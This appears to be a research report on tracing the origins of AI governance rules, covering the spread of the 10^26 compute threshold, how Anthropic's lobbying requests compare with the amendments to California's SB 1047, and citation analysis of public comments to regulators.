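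In May, OpenAI and Microsoft supported a compute trigger without naming a figure. OpenAI suggested a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold" for future superintelligence, and Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today". In July, the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues discussed compute as one of several ways to identify potentially dangerous models. Pistillo and colleagues cite it for that idea, but cite other documents for the 10^26 figure. Also in July, Gillian Hadfield and co-authors proposed a registry of large models, with a threshold slightly above GPT-4's capabilities.

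The figure 10^26 appears in two proposals from September 2023. The Future Society, a think tank, suggested it as the point at which governments might prohibit development. On 19 September, Alstott, a RAND scientist, suggested requiring developers to protect models above it from theft, and described it as "several times larger than any AI system made before". Biden signed the order 41 days after Alstott's proposal.

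There is evidence that RAND contributed text to the order. A critical 2024 letter to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, states that RAND admitted helping to draft the order. The letter cites Politico's report that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on Section 4, which contains both thresholds. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) gives a similar account, but it also relies on Politico, so it isn't independent confirmation.

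The letter goes too far when it claims that the order captures all six recommendations in a RAND official's testimony, which appears to be Alstott's. Alstott wanted developers above 10^26 to maintain security procedures, while the order only made companies report the measures they took. Alstott also wanted independent assessments that could hold back an unsafe model, but the order asked for test results.

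RAND may well have supplied the figure. But Alstott had worked on the National Security Council and in the White House science office before joining RAND, so the testimony could have repeated a number that officials were already discussing. Dated drafts of Section 4 would show whether the number appeared there before the testimony, but nobody appears to have published them.

The 10^23 figure for biological models is even harder to trace. Policy researchers had argued in a September 2023 submission to the US Treasury that thresholds for fields like biosecurity should work differently from general ones. The Future Society had used 10^23, but for a tier of general-purpose models. Neither precedent explains why the order set its biology threshold at 10^23.

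### How Europe reached 10^25

The European figure came out of negotiations in late 2023. Spain, which then chaired the EU's Council of national governments, proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" models. France and Germany opposed this, as Agence Europe's *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported in November. Meanwhile, the European Parliament's two lead negotiators had drafted four criteria with firm thresholds, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*.

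Outside groups disagreed about compute thresholds. RCG, an organisation that works on global catastrophic risks, asked for a frontier tier "initially defined by compute-based thresholds" and pointed to the white paper's appendix on definitions. In an October paper on the same negotiations, Google (2023) called criteria based on compute "unsuitable". OpenAI and Microsoft, which belonged to the Frontier Model Forum with Google, had supported a compute trigger. The industry therefore had no single position that a researcher could trace into the law.

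By 7 December the negotiators had settled on 10^25. Based on press coverage from 20 November, Pistillo and colleagues think an earlier draft may have had a threshold above 10^26. If so, the EU started near or above the American figure and then moved down. European drafters could still have looked at the order, which Biden had signed three weeks before that coverage, even though the final thresholds differ. The published record does not show who asked for the lower number.

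### What a matching number is worth

Published proposals from 2023 and the two governments' rules together include thresholds for general models at 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27. A drafter who had never seen the order and picked one of these four at random would have a one in four chance of picking the order's figure. Two drafters picking independently in this way would have the same chance of matching each other.

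If p is the chance that an independent drafter would choose the source's figure, and a copyist always keeps it, then a match changes the odds of copying as follows:

$$\text{odds after the match}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{1}{p}$$

With p = 1/4, a match multiplies the odds of copying by four. This raises an initial probability of 50 percent to 80 percent, and one of 10 percent to 31 percent.

Even this estimate overstates the evidence, because the four figures were not equally likely. The research group Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and no known model had passed 10^26 in 2023. Anyone who wanted a round number just above every existing model would have chosen 10^26 without copying it. If 60 percent of independent drafters would have done so, a match multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.7, which raises an even chance to 63 percent.

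Maldonado reports that Grok 3, xAI's model from February 2025, was the first trained with more than 10^26 operations. A legislator choosing a new threshold that autumn to exclude existing models would have needed a higher figure. SB 53 still became law in September 2025 with a threshold of 10^26, which suggests that legislators took the number from an earlier text. This evidence is not decisive, because by then the threshold could have had a different purpose, such as covering the best models already on sale.

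Most of the matches among the order, SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law repeat one decision, so their agreement counts for less than it might seem to. New York copied SB 53, and the same senator wrote both California bills. If the drafters had each chosen independently, the chance of all five agreeing would be 1 in 256.

### Details that travel with the number

The conditions around a threshold give a researcher more to compare:

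| Text | Operations counted | Later fine-tuning | Training-cost condition | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Integer or floating-point | Not mentioned in the clause | None | Commerce Department |
| SB 1047, final | Integer or floating-point | Separate trigger at 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | Over $100 million | State agency, from 2027 |
| SB 53 | Integer or floating-point | Added to the total | None | Legislature, after annual reviews |
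| EU AI Act | Floating-point | Added to the total | None | European Commission |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually for a particular task.

The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" is a better clue to copying than the number 10^26. Alstott wrote just "operations" and the EU wrote "floating point operations". A careful lawyer could add "integer" independently, to stop developers from avoiding the rule by training with whole numbers. Suppose that 10 percent of independent drafters would add it and 60 percent would choose 10^26. If the two choices are unrelated, 6 percent would do both, and a match on both multiplies the odds of copying by about 17. These percentages are illustrative.

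The introduced version of SB 1047 contains the order's entire 14-word run, from "trained" to "operations", and appeared just over three months after the order. The bill's wording is therefore far more likely to have come from the order, or from a draft of it, than to match by coincidence. The EU text describes the same idea as a "cumulative amount of computation" and shares hardly any of the 14-word run.

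SB 53 and the EU both count fine-tuning toward a model's total compute, but this is weaker evidence of borrowing because drafters in both places had the same obvious reason to do it. Otherwise, a developer could stop just below the threshold and continue training under another name. SB 1047's method for fine-tuning is much more distinctive. If another bill paired "three times 10^25" with $10 million, the pair would almost certainly have come from SB 1047.

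The $100 million condition is partly a restatement of the 10^26-operation threshold. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, March 2024) calculates the cost of a training run that size. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so at 40 percent efficiency it completes 2.88 × 10^18 in an hour. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes 34.7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour that costs $69 million, or $104 million after adding half again for failed runs and other problems. Two drafters who each calculated the cost of 10^26 operations could therefore arrive at $100 million independently.

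New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 with the same two thresholds as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and a $100 million training cost. The two numbers are not independent, so treating them as separate matches would count much of the evidence twice. But computing had become cheaper since Clark's calculation, so a drafter estimating the cost of 10^26 operations again in 2025 might have reached a lower number. Keeping $100 million is therefore some evidence that New York's drafters took the condition from SB 1047.

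The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 also covered models expected to perform as well as one trained on 10^26 operations "in 2024". This test widened the bill's coverage, and legislators later replaced it with the cost condition, which narrowed coverage. A bill elsewhere that measured models against 2024 performance would probably derive from the May text rather than a later version.

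### Other reasons to share a figure

Legislators can adopt a number without an advocate persuading them. Wiener publicly defended 10^26 as "a clear way to exclude" models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. The executive order was also a convenient public source, because a state that copied its threshold would have had a figure companies already knew and a federal precedent its lawyers could cite.

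A common threshold also reduces the work of complying. A developer that has estimated a model's training compute for California can use the same estimate in New York and Illinois, and a different number would create models that were "frontier" in some states but not others. This gives later legislators a reason to keep 10^26 even if they doubt it is the right threshold.

Many people doubt that compute thresholds measure risk well. Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere's nonprofit arm, found "no clear scientific support" for using them this way. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, said that by "general consensus" compute was the best measure available. This disagreement affects the tracing because, if research showed that danger begins near 10^26, independent drafters would tend to reach that number from the same evidence. The weaker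 the scientific case, the more likely it is that laws share the figure because their drafters were reading each other's work or wanted a line just above GPT-4.

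## Matching lobbying submissions to changes between drafts

A lobbying letter can lead to changes in a law even if legislators copy none of its wording. Its author may ask them to delete a section, raise a threshold or extend a deadline, and a search for shared wording will miss all three. To trace such requests, researchers compare the letter with the changes between the drafts that came before and after it.

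The researcher first splits the letter into separate requests and records the exact words of each, the clause it concerns and the change it asks for. The list also includes requests to leave a clause alone, because these produce no change between drafts when they succeed. The researcher then aligns the two drafts, lists every change, and marks each one as requested, opposed or unrequested. The researcher also marks each request as adopted, partly adopted or rejected.

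The marks on requests give the share of a group's demands that were met, while the marks on changes give the share of the rewriting that the group had asked for. A company could get everything it wanted and still have asked for only a small part of the rewriting. The researcher also needs to repeat the marking for other groups, since several may have asked for the same deletion.

### Measuring the distance between two drafts

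Political scientists used to do this by hand. One team followed nearly 5,000 proposed amendments to 231 European laws to see which ones survived. Hermansson and Cross (2016), in *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts*, automate the comparison of drafts with *edit distance*, the lowest cost of turning one text into another. In the standard version, Levenshtein distance, deleting or inserting a word costs 1 and replacing a word costs 2. If $C_{p,q}$ is the cost of turning the first p words of the old draft into the first q words of the new one, then:

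$$C_{p,q}=\min\left(C_{p-1,q-1}+r,\;1+\min(C_{p-1,q},\,C_{p,q-1})\right)$$

Here r is 0 if word p of the old draft is the same as word q of the new one, and 2 if they differ. The grid resembles the one in Smith-Waterman, but the path has to cover both texts from start to finish, not just the best-matching passage. For example, the July 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 banned the release of a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The final text has "will cause or materially enable". Replacing "can" with "will" adds 2 and inserting "materially" adds 1, so the distance is 3.

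Levenshtein distance counts a moved paragraph as one long deletion and one long insertion. Hermansson and Cross's program DocuToads recognises moved passages of more than a few words and counts each move as a single edit. The two institutions' versions of the EU's Socrates education programme had the same list of activities in different articles. Levenshtein distance counted 1,768 edits between them, while DocuToads counted 396.

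They tested both methods on 20 European laws in which other researchers had identified 525 substantive amendments by hand. Across 60 pairs of drafts, the DocuToads count explained 84 percent of the variation in the hand count, compared with 73 percent for Levenshtein. They then examined the 100 articles on which DocuToads and the human coders disagreed most. In 31 of them the coders had counted a very small edit as an amendment, and in 15 the coders had missed a substantive change.

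Hermansson and Cross acknowledge that edit distance has the same weakness as the similarity scores described earlier, because adding "not" or changing a budget figure counts as a very small edit.

### Anthropic's 15 requests on SB 1047

SB 1047 is a good test because the legislature published many drafts and one company sent a detailed list of requests. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) gives the dates of the drafts. Legislators had amended the bill eight times when Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, on 23 July. The committee passed the bill with amendments on 15 August. The legislature printed them on 19 August and amended the bill once more on 22 August.

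The table compares the 3 July draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) with the enrolled version, the text that both houses passed, so it includes the changes of 22 August. A "protocol" is the written safety and security plan that the bill required of developers. Anthropic presented the first six requests as its main changes.

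| Request | Enrolled bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only the duty to have, publish and follow a protocol, honesty about it, and imminent catastrophic risks | Main penalties only for harm or imminent risk, but court orders for any violation | Partly adopted |
| Count the protocol's quality when judging "reasonable care" | Included, with three other factors | Adopted |
| Abolish the new Frontier Model Division | Division gone, some powers moved to an existing agency, oversight board kept | Partly adopted |
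| Delete the rule on uniform pricing | Deleted | Adopted |
| Delete identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept | Rejected |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements about the protocol and failures to follow it | Still covers any unreasonable risk of critical harm | Rejected |
| Expect less precise, less reproducible test plans | Detailed test records due before release, not before training | Partly adopted |
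| Make clear that outsiders may test a model that has not yet passed its tests | "Reasonable evaluation" exempted | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed | Adopted |
| Drop the catch-all category of harm and exclude military operations | Neither done | Rejected |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the Division | Required, with a copy to the attorney general | Adopted |
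| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Kept, with lighter duties | Rejected |
| Cover fine-tuned models only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Above $10 million | Partly adopted |
| Replace deletion of model weights as a remedy with secure storage | Deletion no longer named, no replacement | Partly adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours | Rejected |

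That makes five requests adopted, five partly adopted and five rejected. The success rate is 33 percent if only full adoption counts, 67 percent if partial adoption counts too, and 50 percent if each partial adoption counts as half. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill".

The agreement is partly luck, since another coder could reasonably mark the end of the Frontier Model Division as a full success. The count also gives the pricing rule the same weight as the limits on enforcement, although Anthropic cared far more about the limits.

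### What a search for shared text would have found

Anthropic mostly described the changes it wanted instead of drafting them. The clearest new match between its July letter and the enrolled bill is the eight-word run "in determining whether the developer exercised reasonable care", which introduces the factors Anthropic had asked for. This phrase is close to stock language in negligence law, so by itself it would be weak evidence that the wording came from the letter.

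The search would miss the other four adopted requests. The pricing rule is the simplest example. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described it as requiring developers and operators of large computing clusters to have a "transparent, uniform, publicly available price schedule". The enrolled bill has no corresponding text, though its section numbers skip from 22604 to 22606, and only a comparison of the drafts shows what was removed.

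The July draft's testing rule required a protocol, written before training began, that "provides sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The enrolled bill keeps all 11 of those words but uses them to describe records that a developer must keep, "as and when reasonably possible", before releasing a model. Software that looks for shared text would report no change, and DocuToads would report a move. Neither result would show that the developer could now decide on its tests during training, a change that addressed Anthropic's complaint that training runs may last several months.

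The July draft covered any model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, regardless of what the fine-tuning cost. Legislators adopted a cost threshold of $10 million. Anthropic's proposed threshold would also have been $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, but $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion.

Drafters inserted the $10 million condition in four places, and two of them look like pasting errors. The bill defines a "covered model derivative" as, among other things, a copy fine-tuned with *no more* than 3 × 10^25 operations. Read literally, the new condition limits that part of the definition to copies whose fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. It would exclude a copy fine-tuned for $1 million, which the drafters almost certainly did not intend. DocuToads is based on the assumption that drafters of laws move text but do not duplicate it, so a program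 built on that assumption would treat the extra copies as new writing.

### Changes that Anthropic had not requested

On 15 August the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, published a list of the committee's amendments. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* groups them into 19 items. Eleven at least partly match something in Anthropic's July letter. The other eight include moving a planned public computing cluster to the University of California and allowing officials to publish whistleblower complaints.

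Some of the eight changes made the bill stricter. The Government Operations Agency gained the power to issue binding rules for auditors, whereas the abolished division could only have offered guidance. Anthropic listed this power among its concerns in its August letter. The board overseeing the agency's work also grew from five members to nine.

Two further changes are missing from Calvin's list and easy to overlook. One moved the start of yearly independent audits from 1 January 2028 in the July draft to 1 January 2026 in the enrolled bill. Any measure of text distance would count this as a single edit, but it brought a costly duty forward by two years. Anthropic had not mentioned audits in July.

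The other change is the exemption for "reasonable evaluation", which met one of Anthropic's requests but came with a tighter rule. The July version banned only commercial or public use of an unreasonably risky model, while the enrolled bill banned use for any purpose other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. A developer that let its own engineers write code with such a model would have complied with the July version but violated the final one. Because the two changes are absent from the list, legislators may have made them on 22 August, and the printed draft of 19 August would show whether they did.

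Losing strike-out marks can also make a comparison show false concessions. The plain-text copy of the July draft on LegiScan appears to run deleted and added words together. It includes a duty to obtain a "certificate of compliance" from an accredited auditor, just before the audit rule that seems to have replaced it. A program that read this copy as the July text would wrongly record that legislators gave up the certificate in August.

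### Other explanations for the same changes

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. He also said that they "do not reflect 100% of the changes requested by Anthropic", according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. His statements are much better evidence of a connection between Anthropic's requests and the amendments than the table is, because he was in a position to know.

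But he also credited others, telling TechCrunch that the changes addressed concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry", a remark reprinted in Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. Calvin attributes the removal of the pricing rule to feedback from start-ups and larger companies, and the removal of the division to people worried about "excessive institutional overhead". Legislators had also been revising the bill for months. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) was already considering further amendments at its hearing on 18 June. Some of the August changes might have happened even if Anthropic had never written.

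Comparing success rates would help distinguish these explanations, but many of the other parties had not asked for anything specific enough to score. For example, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's position, a general objection that cannot be matched to a clause.

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill. After the amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the "additional flexibility and clarity" but still saw substantial problems. A table of adopted requests would list none for these opponents, even though Newsom vetoed the bill as they had asked. Because of the veto, the changes Anthropic had won never took effect.

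In 2024, legislators rejected Anthropic's proposal for a 15-day reporting deadline, but the same deadline later became law in SB 53. Although the match doesn't show that legislators took the number from the company's letter, the request would have counted as a failure in a success rate calculated in August 2024.

### OpenAI's paper on the EU AI Act

In June 2023 TIME published a paper OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022. The company argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. It objected in particular to an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they generated text or images that people could mistake for human work. The version of the AI Act the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 did not contain that wording, and it placed a separate, lighter set of duties on "foundation models".

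The paper looks less successful when compared with the earlier drafts as well as those two texts. The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 classified systems by their intended purpose and had no special rules for general-purpose AI. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed that a general-purpose system should not fall under the act merely because someone had put it on the market. OpenAI was therefore defending an existing government position against later amendments.

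A fair test would score only requests that don't match an earlier draft or someone else's earlier submission. Little of OpenAI's central argument would remain, because Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for the main duties to fall on companies that put general-purpose models to high-risk uses. A request that no one else had made, especially one with an unusual exception or figure, would be better evidence of influence.

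### Ten thousand responses to one plan

A researcher can list the requests in one letter by hand, but not those in the 10,068 published responses on the US AI Action Plan. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, built a searchable database of the recommendations in those responses. The database records what respondents asked for, but someone still has to determine which requests officials adopted.

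Language models can do the listing if each entry is easy to check. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) used a model to process 4,322 responses to an EU consultation on a planned consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act. The model labelled the topics in each passage and had to copy out the words that supported each label. It produced 15,368 labels with 20,951 quotations, and 99.1 percent of the quotations matched the source exactly or approximately. The model could also add topics that were not on the original list, and these made up 11.4 percent of the labels. They included concerns that a fixed list would have missed, such as the ownership of digital goods.

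A matching quotation shows that the respondent wrote the words, but not that the model labeled them correctly. The labels also identify topics, not requests, so a supporter and an opponent of age verification would receive the same label. To score lobbying success, a researcher would have to instruct the model to record what each respondent wanted done as well as the topic.

The Action Plan is harder to trace because the White House published it in July 2025 without releasing an earlier draft. A researcher can measure only overlap between the responses and the plan, and overlap is almost guaranteed. Suppose that 1 percent of respondents would have recommended any given action on their own initiative. About 100 of the 10,068 responses would then match each action in the plan, even if officials had read none of them. A more informative test would be whether one group's requests appear in the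 plan more often than those of similar groups, especially requests that few others made.

### Lobby papers and the European Parliament

Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, looked for such links across the 2014–2019 parliamentary term. They collected 48,970 position papers from 2,558 lobby groups and compared them with members' speeches and proposed amendments. A language model summarised the papers and speeches. For each amendment, it read the old and new wording and wrote a sentence that a lobbyist seeking the change might have put in a position paper. The researchers then measured similarity with sentence embeddings.

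The model correctly identified a change from "shall" to "should" as turning a requirement into a recommendation, but it tended to produce false details when an amendment deleted a whole article or added a new one. The researchers therefore dropped about 15 percent of the amendments, keeping 88,853 of 104,996. A lobby group whose main success was getting an article deleted would look less successful in this study than it was.

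Embedding similarity also distinguished poorly between agreement and opposition. A speech and a paper that both supported a European pension product had a similarity of 0.916. A speech in favour of the EU-US Privacy Shield, an arrangement for transferring personal data, scored 0.904 against a paper that opposed it. The researchers added a second model that checks whether two texts contradict each other, which removed matches like the one on the Privacy Shield.

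There is no list of which groups influenced which members, so the researchers tested their scores against retweets and disclosed meetings. They report the chance that a linked pair scores higher than an unlinked one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For meetings, the similarity between papers and amendments reached 0.77. Multiplying the number of papers a group had published by the number of amendments a member had proposed reached 0.72. The similarity scores may therefore predict meetings mostly because active lobby groups meet active members.

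At the cut-off Suresh and colleagues chose, the method flagged 32.5 percent of the pairs linked by a retweet and 5 percent of the others. The 666 members and 1,676 groups with known Twitter accounts make about 1.1 million pairs, of which 8,754 had a retweet link. If the rates hold across all of them, the method would flag about 2,800 linked pairs and 55,000 unlinked ones, a precision of about 5 percent. True precision is probably higher, because a member and a group can agree without ever retweeting each other. Suresh and colleagues found only a few false matches when they read a small sample.

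They warn that a link means similar views, not influence, and they published only aggregate results to avoid harming individual members' reputations. They also left out individual companies, which rarely publish position papers. The study would have excluded the paper OpenAI sent to officials, both because it came from a company and because it had not been published.

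## Following citations

Citations name their sources, so they show the direction of borrowing, which a search for shared wording leaves the researcher to work out. They can also reveal an idea that a drafter has completely reworded. But a citation doesn't prove that the writer used the document, and writers can use documents without citing them. Statutes rarely cite anything except other laws, so researchers mostly follow citations in related documents, such as consultation responses, committee analyses, expert reports and official guidance.

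Lerner (2017), in *Using Ideas As My Maps*, combined the two methods in a thesis on the US Congress. He counted citations of think tanks in floor speeches and committee records to learn which experts Congress was hearing from. He then used passage alignment to compare hearing testimony with the text of the Dodd-Frank Act and three other financial laws, to learn whose words ended up in the laws.

### From a footnote to an organisation

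The researcher extracts the references from each document, then identifies the work each one cites and the organisation behind it. Next, they classify the sources and how the writer used them, and count them. They can repeat the process on an important source to follow the chain further back.

The results depend on what counts as a citation. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied comments on US federal *dockets*, the public files that agencies open when they propose a rule or ask for information. It counted only references marked by a hyperlink, a footnote or an entry in a reference list, so a comment that mentioned the EU's privacy law only by name did not count as citing it. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* also searched for names in the text. It found 898 links between a state and a source, and 28.8 percent of them came only from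 a name, so the stricter rule would have missed them.

Identifying cited organisations is difficult because one organisation may appear under several names. Tran and colleagues treated "Google LLC", "Google Inc." and subsidiaries such as DeepMind as one organisation. Separate names can also hide a connection. Of the 36 jurisdictions in the school study, 28 cite TeachAI, 16 cite Code.org and 16 cite Digital Promise, all nonprofits. But Code.org helped launch TeachAI, and the three wrote TeachAI's toolkit together, so a state that cites all three may be relying on one group of authors.

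Errors also accumulate along a chain of citations. About 81 percent of the footnotes and references that Tran and colleagues' software extracted were correct. For research articles without a ready identifier, their search found the right database record in 141 of 161 checked cases (87.6 percent). If the two kinds of error are independent, about 71 percent of such references are right at both steps. A chain with two links, from a law to a report and from the report to a paper, would then be right only about half the time, so a person needs to check any chain that supports a claim.

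### Who cites what to American regulators

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for terms such as "frontier model" and found 208 results. They kept 40 dockets, from ten agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response such as a report. Of the 13,698 comments on these dockets, they dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed extra attachments and near-identical letters from organised campaigns, leaving 2,664 comments. The appendix lists only 26 dockets for a statistical model that includes all 2,664, so some of the 40 apparently contributed none.

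The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the citations, using separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. The team tested it on 101 documents in which people had marked 4,813 passages. With near matches counted as correct, precision for citations was 80 to 82 percent and recall was 81 to 90 percent. The main text requires at least 85 percent similarity for a near match, but the appendix gives 75 percent for sentences and references and 80 percent for links. The lower thresholds would produce higher scores.

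Of the 26,540 classified citations, 54 percent were websites, 20 percent research articles, 19 percent government resources and 6 percent legal sources. Fixed rules sorted most of them, for example by treating a ".gov" address as a government resource. Another model, Claude Opus 5, searched the web to classify 2,714 that the rules could not place. The team kept the 1,355 answers that the model marked as high confidence and found 620 correct in a sample of 623.

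The table compares commenters with businesses after the researchers adjusted for comment length. The last column gives the share of the research works cited by each group that came from the commenter's own organisation.

| Commenter | Citations per comment (business = 1) | Own research among works cited |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.00 | 15.6% |
| Individual | 0.62 | Not applicable |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.6% |
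| Government body | 2.15 | 15.6% |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 13.7% |
| University | 2.40 | 40.3% |

Universities cited research articles at 7.84 times the rate of businesses, and government bodies cited government resources at 3.33 times the rate. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited more legal and government sources than businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write from experience while their associations argue in the terms that agencies use. About 42 percent of research citations were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, and this share did not differ reliably between groups.

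Of 779 commenters, 55.8 percent cited their own organisation's work at least once, but the 38 that did so most made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (54.8 percent). They averaged about 55 each, compared with just over two for the other 741. The 38 included 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Organisations that comment often and at length will have high totals, but large differences remained when the researchers adjusted for length and number of citations. They estimate that 95 percent of organisations self-cite at between 0.17 and 5.85 times the typical rate for their type.

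In the paper's results, universities cited their own research far more often than businesses did, although the discussion states that businesses "most often refer to their own research". Businesses stand out only in the kind of their own research they cited, since 64.1 percent of those works were preprints, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

### What the citations show about capture

*Information capture* is the idea that companies gain control over regulators by supplying large amounts of complex technical information. Tran and colleagues found "little support" for the view that public comments alone have this effect, because businesses cited less evidence than most other groups. They attribute the risk to the few organisations, of any type, that repeatedly cite themselves. They add that AI companies can also influence policy through channels such as lobbying, the media and testimony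 to Congress.

The evidence against capture is weaker than it looks because a company can overwhelm an agency with its own test results and cost estimates without citing anything. The business category also covers all kinds of firms, so its average may not apply to the few that build frontier models.

Tran and colleagues borrow two terms from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An "issue advocate" argues for one policy, and an "honest broker" sets out a wider range of choices. The researchers consider civil society groups honest brokers because these groups cite many types of source. But a campaign group could cite fifty reports, articles and laws that all support its position. The researchers acknowledge that their data do not record which policies a comment endorses, and that they did not examine how commenters used each source. They also could not measure any effect on regulators, since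 many of the dockets have not led to a regulation.

### When an agency cites a comment

An agency's citation of a comment shows that the agency noticed it, but not that the comment changed the rule. In *Hearing, Not Heeding*, Alexander Love (2026) examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found, as Tran and colleagues report, that roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

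American agencies must respond to significant comments, and courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored them. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, explains that courts long treated this duty as part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary. About a decade ago, the Supreme Court described it as a procedural requirement in its own right. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court, while keeping control of the policy.

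The remaining third does not measure successful lobbying either, because an agency may cite a comment beside a change it had already decided to make. Some of the two-thirds may be successful comments that asked the agency to keep its proposal.

Love's result also affects studies that use citations to measure responsiveness. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) counted how often the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, cited comments from members of Congress in its final rules, and found that it responded more to higher-quality comments than to powerful members. If Love is right, these citations may show which comments the regulator felt it had to answer, not which ones changed its rules.

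Comparing the text of proposed and final rules gives a more direct measure. *DOCKET* (2026) sampled 1,000 cases, each with a comment, a provision of a proposed rule and the matching provision of the final rule. A language model judged that the final rule had adopted wording from the comment in 13.8 percent of cases and that the agency had addressed the concern in its own words in another 15.8 percent. It labelled 35.4 percent as rejections, and in the rest the comment and the rule only shared a topic. A human checker confirmed 80 percent of the labels for adopted wording, which would reduce the 13.8 percent to about 11. Because the sample contains only comments already matched to a provision, the rate for all comments is probably lower.

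Adopted wording was more common in provisions that agencies added (26.0 percent) than in those they modified (10.8 percent). *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), by Jianing Fan and Yue Yao, traces individual legal obligations from proposed to final rules at the Environmental Protection Agency instead of looking for shared wording. Tran and colleagues list the paper among studies that found at best weak links between what commenters asked for and what final rules contain.

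### Citations and copied wording in school guidance

*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* measured citations and copying in the same 36 documents, from 35 states and Puerto Rico. The documents cite 328 distinct sources, and 219 of these appear in only one state's guidance. The sources most states share are mainly federal privacy laws, the US Department of Education and TeachAI.

Twenty-one jurisdictions cite another state's work, 61 times in total. One of the researchers read each passage to see how the writers had used the cited work. Only eight citations were explicit adoptions, such as material that Wisconsin presents as "borrowed from" Washington. The other 53 were footnotes, entries in reference lists and suggested resources. Counting every citation as an adoption would have given a total almost eight times as high.

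Citations revealed borrowing that a search for copied text could easily miss, since a state can adopt another state's model and describe it in entirely new words. North Carolina and Ohio build on Washington's "Human–AI–Human" model, in which a person begins and ends each task done with AI. North Dakota builds on North Carolina's plan for introducing AI in schools. A chain of citations shows that an idea spread only if the same idea appears at every link. These citations don't show that an idea spread from Washington to North Dakota, because North Carolina borrowed a model of classroom use and North Dakota borrowed a plan.

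Text matching showed how heavily some states had relied on TeachAI. Wyoming used its template word for word. In the citation count, Wyoming would look the same as a state that merely listed TeachAI's toolkit as further reading. The study's authors add that their text comparison captures spread that citation analysis would miss. Neither method covers everything:

| | Wording matches | Wording does not match |
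|---|---|---|
| Source cited | Acknowledged copying, or a quotation | A reworded idea, or a reference with no use behind it |
| Source not cited | Unacknowledged copying, a common source or boilerplate | Unacknowledged reworded ideas, which neither method can find |

The paper discloses that its first author helped write Washington's guidance, which is among the most cited. It also notes that Washington and Oregon published early, so other states have had more time to cite them. But California published its guidance in September 2023, before Washington, and only four states cite it, so timing is not the whole explanation.

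### Policy citation databases and their gaps

Researchers who want to cover many countries usually start with a database. Overton, a commercial service, collects policy documents from governments, international bodies and think tanks, and links them to the research and other policy documents they cite. A researcher can look up one organisation's papers and get a list of the policy documents that cite them. The list can miss citations, either because Overton never collected the document or because it failed to recognise the reference.

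Recognition is a particular problem for AI governance because many of the main texts are reports, company policies and web pages rather than journal articles. Only a fifth of the citations that Tran and colleagues classified were to research articles, so counting journal articles alone would miss most of the evidence in those comments. It would probably also undercount the work of organisations such as METR and GovAI, which publish much of it as reports. Leaving out preprints would miss even more. Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne, whose work Tran and colleagues cite, found that preprints rose from 5 percent of research citations in AI policy documents in 2015 to 40 percent in 2024.

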